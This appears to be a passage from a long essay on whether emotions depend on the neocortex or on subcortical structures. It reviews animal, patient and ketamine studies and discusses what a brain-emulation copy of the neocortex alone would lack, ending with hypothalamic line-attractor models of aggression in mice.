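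Later work distinguished two kinds of attack. Stimulating some sites made a cat hiss, bare its teeth and raise its fur, while stimulating others made it attack as it would attack prey, without this display. The Columbia slides place the angry response in the lateral hypothalamus, but *Emotion* places it in the ventromedial part, towards the middle and underside. Both sites are well below the neocortex. As Merker notes, deep-electrode surveys of the brain tend to find the most complete and natural-looking reactions in the midbrain and the region just above it. Stimulation further forward or further back more often produces only fragments of these reactions.

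In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences*, Panksepp (2011) groups such reactions into seven systems, concentrated in ancient regions below the cortex. He calls them SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY, using capitals to distinguish the brain systems from the everyday words. For example, SEEKING produces eager exploration, and PANIC/GRIEF produces the distress of a young animal separated from its mother.

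Panksepp had a test for his view that these systems produce feelings as well as movements. He reasoned that animals would not care whether the current was on or off if it only drove their muscles. In fact, they learn to turn it on at some sites and to escape it at others. In his early experiments, rats would work to turn on stimulation that made them attack quietly, like a predator, but would turn off stimulation that made them attack angrily. The two kinds of attack evidently felt different to the rats, though they would look fairly similar to the victim.

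The test is good evidence that these states have a valence and that this valence guides learning, but it is weaker evidence of feeling. A designer could easily extend the one-number fear program from the previous section so that it learned to avoid whatever raised its number, and few people would conclude that the program felt worse when the number rose. Panksepp could reply that a rat's brain, unlike a short program, resembles ours. This seems reasonable, but the argument then depends on the resemblance between rats and people, and the lever test shows only which states the rat prefers.

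Surgeons sometimes stimulate in or near the hypothalamus of awake patients while placing electrodes to treat another condition, and the patients can describe what the stimulation feels like. Wilent and colleagues (2010) set off panic in one patient by stimulating the ventromedial hypothalamus, and needed less current as the electrode went deeper into that region. Bejjani and colleagues (2002) saw a patient with Parkinson's disease become briefly aggressive when they stimulated the back of the hypothalamic region.

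These are single cases, but the panic is more informative than hissing in cats because the patient could report the feeling. It shows that activity in the hypothalamus can start a feeling of panic, but not that the feeling occurs there, since both patients had a working cortex that could receive signals from the hypothalamus.

*Emotion* includes a recording of an epileptic seizure that began in a patient's right hippocampus and involved the amygdala, but only minimally involved the recording sites in the neocortex. The patient had unusual experiences during the seizure, so an abnormal discharge deep in the brain can change what someone experiences without spreading far through the neocortex. But the neocortex was still working, and its normal activity may have contributed to the experiences.

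### Fear without an amygdala, feelings without an insula

Panic can occur without the amygdala, which many popular accounts call the brain's fear centre. S.M., who has lost hers, handles snakes without fear, but carbon dioxide makes her panic as if she were suffocating. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) gave 64 healthy people mixtures containing 0, 9, 17.5 and 35 percent carbon dioxide, without telling them which was which. The more carbon dioxide a mixture contained, the worse they felt, and their descriptions matched the psychiatric definition of panic.

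Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2013) gave the 35 percent carbon dioxide mixture to S.M. and to twins who had lost their amygdalae to the same rare disease. All three panicked, compared with three of twelve people with undamaged brains. With only three patients, the difference may not mean much, but *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* suggests that a healthy amygdala may help restrain panic. People with this damage can also have spontaneous panic attacks.

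The amygdala seems to matter for recognising external dangers and learning about new ones, whereas a lack of air can cause panic by another route. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* lists the hypothalamus and several groups of brainstem cells, alongside the amygdala, as likely parts of the network that responds to carbon dioxide. Merker gives a reason why suffocation should be so vivid. The brain controls breathing without our awareness until blood gases reach dangerous levels. The person may then have to clear their throat or get out of a pit, and an overwhelming feeling arrives together with the need to act.

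The neuroscientist Bud Craig made a similar claim about the insula, an area of cortex folded deep inside each hemisphere that receives signals about the state of the body. He proposed that conscious feelings depend on it. To test this, Antonio Damasio and colleagues (2013) examined a man who had lost both insulae to a viral infection of the brain, and found that he still had every kind of feeling they assessed.

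Panksepp and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms reproduce part of an interview with this patient in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*. He had a sense of self and apparently a sense of humour. When the interviewer asked what he would say if told that his mind was somebody else's, he asked when he'd had the brain transplant. Damasio explains this by proposing that basic feelings arise first in the brainstem, and that the cortex then represents them again and connects them with planning and imagination.

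Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, studied a man with even wider damage on both sides of the brain, affecting the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala. He still found pain unpleasant, and at times reacted to it more strongly than most people would, although brain scans of people in pain usually show activity in the areas he had damaged and many researchers had linked that activity to the suffering in pain.

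These cases are evidence against the view that feeling arises in one small area. They are weaker evidence against the view that feeling depends on the cortex as a whole. Solms and Panksepp themselves accept this when they say that the patient without insulae refutes only Craig's version of the theory. All of these patients kept a large part of their cortex and used it to tell the researchers how they felt.

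### The case for the cortex

LeDoux helped to discover that rats learn about threats below the auditory cortex, but he disputes that feelings can be inferred from such findings. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, he traces this view to his work with Michael Gazzaniga in the 1970s on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two hemispheres.

In one patient, both hemispheres could read simple commands but only the left could speak. When researchers showed a command to the right hemisphere alone, the patient carried it out. When they asked him why, his left hemisphere readily gave a reason, although it had never seen the command. LeDoux and Gazzaniga wondered whether emotions work similarly, with systems outside awareness producing behaviour that the conscious mind then has to explain.

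If LeDoux is right, a rat without a cortex could fight or freeze without feeling anger or fear. The human cases give his view some support. S.M. felt panic without an amygdala, so fear cannot always consist of activity in the amygdala. LeDoux can explain her panic by saying that her cortex registered her racing heart and desperate need for air, and represented her as being in danger.

People sometimes show an emotion without feeling it. After certain kinds of brain damage, patients may burst into tears or laughter although they are not sad or amused. The psychiatrist Wortis (1942) warned that a person who expresses an emotion is not necessarily experiencing it. He also rejected the idea that the hypothalamus is the body's emotional centre, and thought that emotions required a working cortex.

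The most direct evidence for that requirement comes from adults who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides. They typically enter a vegetative state, in which they are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Merker concedes this, but argues that such damage also disrupts parts of the brainstem that normally receive signals from the cortex. The children lost their cortex before birth, so their brainstems developed without those signals. Merker sees no need to suppose that the children's brains reorganised themselves to make up for the loss, since other mammals also remain responsive without a cortex, including rats that lost it as adults.

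He also cites the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who summarised 750 operations for epilepsy. Penfield removed large sections of cortex while patients were awake and talking to him. They lost particular abilities or kinds of information but stayed conscious throughout. However, no patient lost the entire cortex, so this suggests only that no single removed section was essential for consciousness.

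It is hard to settle this argument by observing behaviour. Merker sees a girl with almost no cortex smile when her baby brother is placed in her arms, and infers that she is pleased. LeDoux could accept the smile and the brain activity that caused it, and still ask whether she felt anything. Merker's inference seems natural to make about a child, though we usually make it about people whose brains are much like our own, and hers differs in the part that LeDoux thinks matters.

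### A brain-wide response to a puff of air

Studies of brain damage show what a brain can do without one of its parts, but they show less about how an undamaged brain produces an emotion. Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* by recording from many brain areas at once in humans and mice.

The researchers needed something mildly unpleasant that they could repeat safely and time precisely, so they used a puff of air to the eye from the machine that eye doctors use to test for glaucoma. Each participant received forty puffs in blocks of eight. Participants blinked at once, then kept their eyes partly closed for longer. The blink is a reflex, but the researchers took the longer squint as a sign of an emotional response, partly because participants called the puffs unpleasant.

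Ketamine, an anaesthetic that at lower doses can make people feel detached from what is happening to them, reduced the emotional response to the air puffs without stopping the blink. In a first test, four healthy volunteers received ketamine on one visit and salt water on another. With ketamine, they still blinked and knew that the puffs were happening, but squinted less and mostly stopped minding.

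The team then tested hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy. Each puff produced a fast signal across much of the brain, followed by slower, persistent activity. Ketamine left most of the fast signal intact but shortened the persistent activity. Mice showed the same pattern. Their squinting built up over a series of eight puffs and faded slowly, and they also became less interested in rewards, which suggests the puffs had put them in a more general negative state.

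A simple model captured this build-up. Suppose that each puff leaves a trace *E* that then decays:

*E(t) = E(0) × e^(−t/τ)*

Here *t* is the time since the puff and *τ* sets how long the trace lasts. If puffs come five seconds apart and *τ* is 20 seconds, 78 percent of a trace remains when the next puff arrives, and after eight puffs the total is almost four times what one puff produces. If *τ* is 2 seconds, only 8 percent remains, and the total barely exceeds that of a single puff. These values are only for illustration. Kauvar and colleagues used a somewhat richer model with a separate time constant for the fast phase. They could reproduce ketamine's effect on the mice's brain activity by shortening only the slow time constant.

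The cortex was heavily involved. In mice, activity in the midbrain and parts of the thalamus tended to rise and fall quickly, while activity in frontal cortex and limbic regions lasted longer. When the researchers silenced the part of the thalamus that passes touch signals from the eye to the cortex, the mice squinted less relative to how much they blinked, which suggests that even this mild reaction depended on more than the brainstem.

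The result is consistent with the studies of animals without a cortex, because a brain may normally use its cortex for something that it can still do, perhaps less well, without one. Smaller structures may also play an important part even when the response is widespread. Kauvar and colleagues note that they did not record densely from the amygdala, so it may contribute more than their results show. They also studied the response to an annoying puff of air, which is much milder than terror or rage.

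The human evidence is also more limited than the brain-wide maps might suggest. Of the fourteen patients given comparable doses of ketamine, the researchers analysed brain recordings from the seven who squinted significantly less on ketamine and recovered afterwards. This selection is reasonable for studying what changes in the brain when the squint changes, but we can't use the recordings to judge how reliably ketamine has this effect. Ketamine also acts all over the brain, so the experiment doesn't show which region's lasting activity mattered.

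The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people* reports that some researchers doubt the state after a puff is an emotion. Michigan Public (2025) includes a related caution that brain activity also persists when a person is concentrating or remembering. One of the team's own experiments adds to this doubt, because a neutral tone also left some persistent activity in the mice's brains, though for less time than a puff did, and ketamine shortened that too. Lasting activity may therefore be common to emotion, attention and memory. The decaying trace in the model also has much the same form as the one-number fear program. The evidence linking the activity to feeling is that people said they minded the puffs less when ketamine cut it short.

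### Behaviour, state and feeling

If "emotion" means behaviour, the neocortex objection is largely right. Without a cortex, cats can still produce a full display of rage, and rats can defend themselves and play. It would be surprising if the human hypothalamus and brainstem had lost this ability altogether, and evidence from the stimulated patients suggests that they haven't. The neocortex still helps the woman in the garden recognise the snake, which is partly why she recoils, and helps her step back onto the path instead of into the pond.

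For the emotional state, the objection is about half right. Subcortical structures can start the state and produce many of its effects, and the recovered rats suggest that they can sustain a version of it. But the state in an undamaged brain also depends on the cortex for much of what sets it off, what it is directed at and probably how long it lasts. A man who spends all day angry about an insult at breakfast needs his neocortex to understand why it was insulting. Asking which region his anger "arises" in is a little like asking which player a football team's goal arises in. (How cells below the cortex keep an aggressive state going is a separate question, and one that work on mice has begun to answer.)

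The objection remains unproven for feeling because the people who can report feeling afraid have most of their cortex, and the animals and children who have lost most of theirs cannot report what they feel. The children's smiles and the rats' choices make it plausible that some feeling survives without a cortex, perhaps more plausible than LeDoux allows, but they do not rule out his view. Since either theory could be right, the safest way to make a copied brain feel fear would be to copy both the cortex and the structures beneath it.

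## What a copy of the neocortex alone would lack, and what adding the limbic system restores

A team that could not yet copy a whole brain might start with the neocortex. Its tissue is fairly uniform, so what they learned about one patch would help with the next. They could also check their work more easily, because problem-solving is easier to test than whether a copy gets angry at the right moments. If they copied only the neocortex of the woman in the garden and gave it a simulated view of the snake, how much of her fear would be left?

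### The neocortex as a map

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the brain-research firm Numenta, expects a machine modelled on the neocortex to be intelligent without wanting anything. In his theory, the human neocortex contains about 150,000 columns of cells. Each column learns models of things by combining what it senses with how the sensor moves, much as you learn the layout of a house by walking from room to room. Thousands of columns model a coffee cup, some by how it looks and others by how it feels, and their combined output identifies the object.

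Hawkins told the podcaster Guy Kawasaki that a copy of the neocortex alone would resemble a map. A general can use a map to plan a war and a merchant can use the same map to plan a trade route, but nothing in the map favours either use. He called the neocortex "emotionless in some sense", because emotions affect it but it does not generate them. He attributed eating, sex and emotion to other parts of the brain. He said builders could give a machine its own drives, but they would have to recreate those other parts, which is very hard.

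In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of Lex Fridman's podcast, Fridman suggested that a system might need some sense of its own mortality to act well in the world. Hawkins replied that the wish to live comes from evolution and has little to do with intelligence. He gave the example of the hummingbird in his backyard, which cares about its young. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, which makes the example stronger than he made it sound. Hawkins accepted that a neocortex alone might do nothing. Its builders would have to add goals and some provision for danger, as carmakers do when they program a car to brake before a collision.

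Hawkins says he is confident because he understands the mechanism he plans to build. That is a good reason to believe him about his machine, since it would be surprising if a system designed only to learn models also felt hunger. It is a weaker reason to believe him about a person's neocortex, which may do more than make models and has spent decades connected to the brain structures beneath it.

### Does an isolated neocortex have goals?

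A more formal argument, based on Panksepp's work, has a similar conclusion. Its premises are that emotions originate outside the neocortex and that the neocortex needs emotions to create goals. If both are true, a neocortex cut off from the rest of the brain has no goals of its own, and a machine built on one could answer questions without trying to keep itself switched on.

The first premise relies on Panksepp's theory that all mammals share seven emotional systems. On this view, the neocortex can restrain the basic emotions and help turn them into contempt or shame, but it does not start them. The animals that fight and play without a cortex are stronger evidence that emotional behaviour can start without the neocortex than that feelings can.

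There is less evidence for the second premise. Some of it comes from Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage had greatly weakened their emotions. They could still reason and solve problems, but they made disastrous decisions and sometimes could not decide at all. This suggests that people need emotion to decide what to do. But the best known of these patients had damage in the frontal lobes, whose surface is mostly neocortex, so their cases are hard to use as evidence that the neocortex only restrains and combines emotions that come from elsewhere.

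The argument also includes the example of a man who puts on a headset to ride a virtual roller coaster. He means to enjoy the ride to the end, but he starts to feel sick and soon wants only to take the headset off. This shows that a feeling can create a goal, but not that only feelings can. That stronger conclusion still depends on Hawkins's claim that the neocortex contains only maps, so the example gives anyone who doubted Hawkins no new reason to agree with him.

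Ordinary goals also suggest that the conclusion is too strong. Someone who wants to get out of debt has to understand interest and wages and predict their circumstances months ahead. The brainstem seems very unlikely to represent all of that, so the neocortex must play a large part in forming the goal, even if the dread of being in debt comes from structures below it.

### How the rest of the brain trains the cortex

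Such goals fit better with an account in which the neocortex starts out with very little knowledge and learns patterns from whatever input it receives. On this account, subcortical structures send it signals that mark some things as good, bad or worth attention, and over the years these signals shape what the person wants.

Suppose you try a new food and it tastes wonderful. Subcortical circuits signal only that the food is good. The cortex learns from that signal, and you now have a new goal of eating the food again. To reach it, you may find out which shop across town sells the food. The cortex has to work that out, because nothing in the subcortical circuits represents a shop.

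Language may develop in a similar way. If a subcortical system marks human speech as important, a baby's cortex will get more practice with speech than with the hum of the fridge. This could help explain why nearly every child learns to talk.

The same account includes a guess that a subcortical circuit produces an unpleasant signal whenever the cortex firmly predicts a poor outcome while faintly representing a better one. The person would feel jealousy if a neighbour has the better outcome, loss if they once had it themselves, and a sense of missing out if they only imagined it. A copied cortex without this circuit could still compare its situation with a neighbour's, but the difference would not bother it.

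This is a hypothesis, and nobody has traced such signals all the way from the brainstem to a person's wish to visit a particular shop. But one of Hawkins's own examples, which he described to Kawasaki, gives it some support. Researchers rerouted signals in young ferrets so that information from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally deals with sound, and the animals came to see with it. Hawkins takes this as evidence that the cortex works in much the same way everywhere. It also suggests that what a piece of cortex does depends heavily on its inputs, which in the woman's case have included the effects of fear all her life.

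A newly built neocortex would have no such history. The copying argument concerns an adult's neocortex, which does.

### What the copied neocortex would keep

The woman's copied neocortex would contain much of what she had learned. It could recognise the snake, and it would include her concept of fear and her knowledge that snakes frighten her, that some bite and that stepping back is sensible. It might also include an old memory of finding a snake in her grandmother's woodshed.

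The copy would have no hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories of events. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy, and for the rest of his life he forgot new events within minutes. The copy would probably forget today's snake within hours. It would also lack whatever the woman's amygdala had learned about danger.

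More importantly, the copy would lack the signals that start the response and keep it going. In the living woman, signals from the amygdala reach the hypothalamus and brainstem, her heart speeds up, and noradrenaline spreads through her cortex and makes her alert. Signals from her pounding heart then travel back to the brain. None of this would happen in the copy, so it might recognise the snake much as it recognised the bench.

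S.M., the patient without an amygdala, gives some idea of what a copy of the neocortex alone would be like, but the copy would lack far more than she does. It might not even be awake, because the cortex depends on the brainstem and thalamus to stay awake, and damage high in the brainstem often causes a coma. The team would have to imitate the signals from these regions well enough to wake the copy before they could find out whether it was calm.

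The copy might also lose its knowledge of fear. According to Barrett's theory, the woman's brain uses the concept of fear to predict what her body is about to do. Each time the copy saw a snake and predicted a pounding heart, none would follow, and a cortex that learned from its errors would gradually stop making that prediction. Similarly, a cook who loses her sense of smell might drift from her recipes over the years because she can no longer smell when a sauce has gone wrong.

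LeDoux's theory makes fear more plausible in this copy. If its cortical networks represented the woman as in danger, the copy might feel a limited form of fear without input from the amygdala.

### Caring about other people

One attraction of copying a human brain, instead of designing a mind from scratch, is that the copy should come with whatever makes people love and look after each other. If that depends partly on subcortical structures, a team that copied only the neocortex could leave it out without noticing, because the copy would still do well on tests of reasoning.

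There is some reason to think that caring for others depends on structures below the cortex. Panksepp's CARE system lies largely there, and rats without a cortex can still raise a litter. A copy of a woman's neocortex alone could probably tell that her sister was crying, and why, and could list what a good sister would do. It is less clear whether it would do any of those things. It might act from habit, or because it still reasoned from the woman's earlier conclusion that kindness was right. But Damasio's patients suggest that a person can reason well about what to do and still fail to do it.

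The copy would presumably lack spite too. Hawkins told Fridman that other parts of the brain are heavily involved in both greed and helping people. A neocortex alone therefore seems more likely to be indifferent than cruel, though indifference could still be harmful in something very capable.

### The three-layer brain

The idea that adding the limbic system would supply the missing emotions owes a lot to the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who divided the brain into three parts that he thought had evolved one after another. The oldest was a "reptilian" brain for basic routines, which included the brainstem and some clusters of cells deep in the hemispheres. In his account, early mammals then added the limbic system, which handled emotion, and later mammals added the neocortex, which did the reasoning. If this were right, a team with a working neocortex could add the limbic system as a separate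 layer and expect emotions.

Neuroscientists who compare brains across species reject this picture. Joseph Cesario and colleagues (2020) explained the objections to their fellow psychologists, whose textbooks often still taught it. All vertebrates have the same main brain divisions, including a forebrain, and reptiles have structures that share an ancestry with our cortex. As mammals evolved, the older parts of the brain changed along with the newer ones, rather than new layers being stacked on an unchanged reptile brain.

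In his interview with Kawasaki, Hawkins calls "reptilian brain" a misnomer, but he seems unsure why people object to it, and he still divides the brain into an old part and a new part. He describes the two as competing. You can decide to hold your breath, but the older structures soon make you breathe again. This is a good example, and it doesn't depend on MacLean's account of how the brain evolved.

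The failure of the three-layer theory doesn't support the idea that a copy of the neocortex alone would have emotions. Rats can defend themselves without a cortex, whatever order the parts of the brain evolved in. But without the theory, there is little reason to expect emotion to occupy one middle layer that a team could add as a unit.

### Where the limbic system ends

Anatomists have never agreed on which structures belong to the limbic system. In 1878, the French anatomist Paul Broca applied the name, from the Latin word for a border, to a ring of cortex around the top of the brainstem. Later researchers connected this ring with emotion and motivation and grouped it with structures beneath the cortex. Almost every list includes the amygdala and the hippocampus. Some add the septal area, the part of the frontal cortex above the eyes, regions that process smell, or the nucleus accumbens,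 a small region involved in reward. The longest lists also include parts of the midbrain.

The shorter lists, which are the ones most people have in mind, leave out several brainstem structures that matter a great deal for emotion.

| Structure | What it does | What the woman's copy might lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal gray, around the fluid-filled channel through the midbrain | Coordinates freezing, flight and defensive attack, and adjusts sensitivity to pain | An organised freeze and jump back from the snake |
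| Parabrachial nucleus, in the upper brainstem | Passes signals about pain, breathing and the internal organs to the amygdala, hypothalamus and thalamus | Much of the information about her body that normally feeds her fear |
| Raphe nuclei, along the midline of the brainstem | Supply most of the brain's serotonin | Slow changes in how easily she becomes afraid or aggressive |
| Locus coeruleus, in the upper brainstem | Supplies most of the cortex's noradrenaline | Sudden alertness when she sees the snake |

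Adding the amygdala, hippocampus, hypothalamus and cingulate cortex would make the copy much more like the woman. Its amygdala could respond to the snake, its hypothalamus could trigger the release of stress hormones in a simulated body, and the copy could remember the episode afterwards. But the amygdala and hypothalamus produce many of their effects through the brainstem, which is still missing, so the copy might begin to be afraid without most of the responses that normally follow.

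The team could use stand-ins for the missing parts, such as a constant level of serotonin and noradrenaline. This might keep the cortex awake, but the copy would be just as alert when it saw a bench as when it saw a snake.

Olkowski could object to this copy almost as strongly as to the copied neocortex. She follows Panksepp in tracing the primary emotions to the brainstem, so she could accept every structure the team added and still say they left out the place where emotions start.

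### Few neurons, many kinds

Neuron counts can make the brainstem and hypothalamus seem less important than they are. *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) estimates, from counts of cell nuclei in samples of liquefied brain tissue, that the human brain has 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion. The cerebral cortex makes up 82 percent of the brain's mass but has only 19 percent of its neurons, or about 16 billion. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. All other regions combined, including the hypothalamus and the whole brainstem, have less than 1 percent of the brain's neurons.

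The amygdala barely changes these totals, whichever region it is counted in. It has about 12 million neurons on each side, or roughly 0.03 percent of the brain's neurons for the two together.

A copy of only the cortex and cerebellum would have more than 99 percent of the brain's neurons but no hypothalamus or brainstem. It would pass the 90 percent threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "whole brain". A copy of the neocortex alone, despite its size, would have less than a fifth of the neurons.

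The small remainder is also unusually varied. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues measured which genes were active in more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 tissue samples, taken from three people who had died. They sorted the cells by similarity into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* highlights the diversity of neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, which include the whole brainstem. According to Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neurons than the cerebral cortex. Siletti said that this had surprised the team a little, and that it probably reflects the complexity of the brainstem's circuits.

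Some neurons were hard to classify, and the researchers called them "splatter neurons". *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* describes them as most abundant in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain, and least abundant in the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex. In the midbrain samples, their gene activity varied more than in any other group of neurons, and data quality did not explain the difference.

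*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* reports a similar pattern in mice, with a very high diversity of cell types in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. Across the brain, it usually took a combination of at least three genes to distinguish one cell type from all the others.

The number of types can be misleading, because it depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, also on mice, found that the many types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another more closely than the smaller number of types in the cortex do. Many of them may follow similar interaction rules, so a modeller could perhaps treat them alike. But it also found that these types usually occupy small areas, whereas cortical types are spread widely. Working out the rules for one type of neuron in the hypothalamus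 might therefore cover only a small group of cells, while the rules for a common cortical type could be used across much of the cortex.

The structures that a cortex-first team would leave out would thus add very little to the cost of running the simulation, since they have so few neurons, but perhaps a great deal to the cost of getting it right. (Knowing a neuron's type also leaves out a lot about its chemistry, which is a separate problem for the copying argument.)

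The neocortex objection does not apply to a copy of the whole brain, which includes all these structures, whatever they are called. It does apply to a copy of the cortex and limbic system, unless the team's list of limbic structures extends down through the brainstem, which would leave out little except the cerebellum.

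## How a brain circuit holds an aggressive state

A small group of neurons in the hypothalamus keeps male mice aggressive during a fight. It is one of the small groups that a team simulating the cortex first would leave out. Neuroscientists can now explain roughly how its activity stores a level of aggression and why that level takes a minute or more to fall. Few emotional states have so detailed an explanation, so this circuit gives a fairly concrete idea of what a simulation would have to include.

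### Attacks triggered by light

The neurons are in the lower, outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Researchers had long provoked attacks with electrodes in the hypothalamus, but an electric current excites many kinds of cell at once. Optogenetics is more selective. Researchers insert a gene that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch them on through a thin optical fibre. In 2011, Dayu Lin and colleagues used this method to make mice attack.

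Later experiments narrowed the effect to neurons that carry a receptor for oestrogen, which male mice also have. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) explains that switching these neurons on starts an attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks. As the light used to switch them on gets stronger, a male goes from sniffing another male to mounting him, a mild form of aggression, and then to attacking him.

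Although these neurons could start a fight, The Transmitter reports that they did not fire consistently while mice were behaving aggressively. Only a few were specific to attack, and most responded during several phases of an encounter. The neurons did not seem to represent fighting, at least when researchers looked at them one at a time.

### A network that can rest anywhere along a line

Nair and colleagues proposed an explanation based on an idea from mathematics. If you nudge a marble in a round bowl, it rolls back to the bottom. In a long, level gutter, a marble pushed up the side also rolls back down, but one pushed along the gutter stays where you left it.

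A network's state at any moment is the activity level of each of its neurons. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the network returns to after a disturbance. The bowl corresponds to a point attractor, which has one resting state. The gutter corresponds to a line attractor, in which the network can rest at any point along a line, so its position can store a quantity, such as how aggressive the animal is.

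A neuron's activity normally fades soon after its input stops, so the network needs some way of keeping itself going. The simplest way is for the neurons to excite one another. A model with one variable shows how this works:

*τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I*

Here *r* is the activity of a group of neurons, *I* is its input from elsewhere, and *τ* is the time constant, which sets how quickly the activity would fade without any feedback. The term *−r* is the fading. The term *wr* is the excitation that the group sends back to itself, and *w* is the strength of that feedback. Collecting the two terms gives

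*τ dr/dt = −(1 − w)r + I*

and once the input stops, the activity decays as

*r(t) = r(0) × e^(−t(1 − w)/τ)*

The group therefore behaves as if its time constant were *τ/(1 − w)*. After that time, 37 percent of the activity remains.

With no feedback, *w* is 0 and the activity fades at its usual speed. If *w* is exactly 1, feedback cancels the fading, and the activity stays where the last input left it. Each new input then adds to the total, which is why such a network is called an integrator. If *w* is greater than 1, the activity grows without limit. In brains, *w* is presumably a little below 1, so the integrators leak, meaning their activity fades slowly.

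In a network of many neurons, the feedback can be strong for one pattern of activity and weak for the others. The pattern with strong feedback lasts, while the others fade quickly, like the marble rolling down the side of the gutter.

The group can make activity last for 100 seconds by using either fast signals with almost perfect feedback or slow signals with much weaker feedback. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

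| | *τ* | *w* | Effective time constant | If *w* falls by 1% | If *w* rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast signals | 0.1 s | 0.999 | 100 s | about 9 s | activity grows without limit |
| Slow signals | 10 s | 0.9 | 100 s | about 92 s | about 110 s |

The two groups would appear to behave the same until the strength of their connections changed slightly. Activity in the fast group would then either fade almost completely within half a minute or grow out of control, while activity in the slow group would hardly change.

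### Reading aggression from the hypothalamus

Nair and colleagues looked for such a line in recordings from male mice. Miniature microscopes on the mice's heads had filmed neurons that glowed when active, while another male intruded on their home cage. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to the neural activity of six mice without using data on what the animals were doing at each moment.

The model summarised each mouse's neural activity in seven or eight dimensions. One dimension had an average time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than the rest. About a fifth of the neurons contributed to it.

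The researchers compared activity along this slow dimension with videos of the mice and found that it was higher during more aggressive behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while they mounted him and 0.82 while they attacked. The researchers could not use any of the other dimensions to distinguish aggressive behaviour from sniffing better than chance.

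The activity also stayed high during pauses. A single attack lasted about five seconds, but the phase of activity in which attacks were most likely lasted about 80 seconds. During that phase, a mouse that had stopped biting looked to an observer much like one that had stopped sniffing, but their recorded brain activity differed.

When the experimenters removed the intruder, the activity declined over tens of seconds. In some tests, they put in a different male 30 to 60 seconds later. His arrival pushed the activity off the line, but it soon returned almost to where it had been.

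Nair and colleagues also gave each mouse a "line attractor score", the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its longest time constant to its second longest. They report that all six mice scored above zero, but this is weak evidence because the longest time constant can't be shorter than the second longest, so no score can be negative. The comparison with the neighbouring medial preoptic area, which controls mating, is more convincing. Scores there were close to zero, and many neurons were active only during particular actions, so the method evidently doesn't find a line attractor in every region.

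The time constant of the slow dimension also differed between mice. In a larger set of 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking, and the time constant accounted for 77 percent of the variation in time spent attacking. Mice may be more aggressive because their aggressive state decays more slowly, but the correlation could also arise because attacking slows the decay, or because a history of fighting causes both.

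A more basic doubt concerned the line itself, because a model fitted to recordings can show that activity fades slowly but not why. The neurons could be following a slow signal from another part of the brain, or perhaps responding to the smell an intruder leaves in the cage. Nair and colleagues said that a definitive test would require directly changing the neurons' activity.

### Moving the state by hand

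To do this, researchers had to hold the mouse's head still under a large microscope, where it could watch other mice fight but couldn't fight itself. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, first recorded from freely moving mice and found that watching a fight produced a similar line to taking part in one. About 70 percent of the neurons that contributed were the same.

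They then let head-fixed mice watch an aggressive male attack a submissive one, and used the recordings to identify the neurons that contributed most to the line. After removing the fighting mice, they activated five of those neurons with a laser for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between bursts.

Activity along the line rose with each burst and did not fall all the way back before the next. It stopped rising after the third burst, which suggests that the line has an end. The researchers also activated five neurons that contributed to a faster dimension. This briefly pushed the activity off the line, and it then returned to about where it had started. If the researchers first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to its new position. Activating randomly chosen neurons had neither effect.

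A lingering smell can't explain why activity rose in step with the laser, so the experiment is good evidence that these neurons help produce the line rather than just follow one that another region produces. It doesn't show that they produce it alone, because a neuron that responds when its neighbour fires may be receiving the signal through another region.

The laser brought the chosen neurons to about the same level of activity as watching a fight had, but the mice showed no obvious change in behaviour. This makes it harder to claim that the researchers had made the mice aggressive. If an emotional state is defined by its effects, a state with no apparent effects might not be an emotional state.

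The most likely answer is that the mice, alone in the dark with their heads clamped, had nobody to attack and no way of attacking. Like the man insulted at breakfast, they could have been in an aggressive state without showing it. Other research supports this answer by showing that reactivating hypothalamic neurons that respond to watching a fight can provoke aggression. But nobody in this experiment moved a mouse's state along the line and then released the mouse to see whether it attacked the next male sooner. Researchers could test this on an emulated mouse with paired runs from one saved state, as they could with the insulted man's copy.

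### The part played by slow chemistry

Vinograd and colleagues also activated neurons one at a time to see which others responded. In about 36 percent of the pairs tested within the line group, one neuron influenced the other more strongly than any line neuron influenced a neuron in the faster group. The line neurons therefore seem to excite one another, as the feedback term in the model requires.

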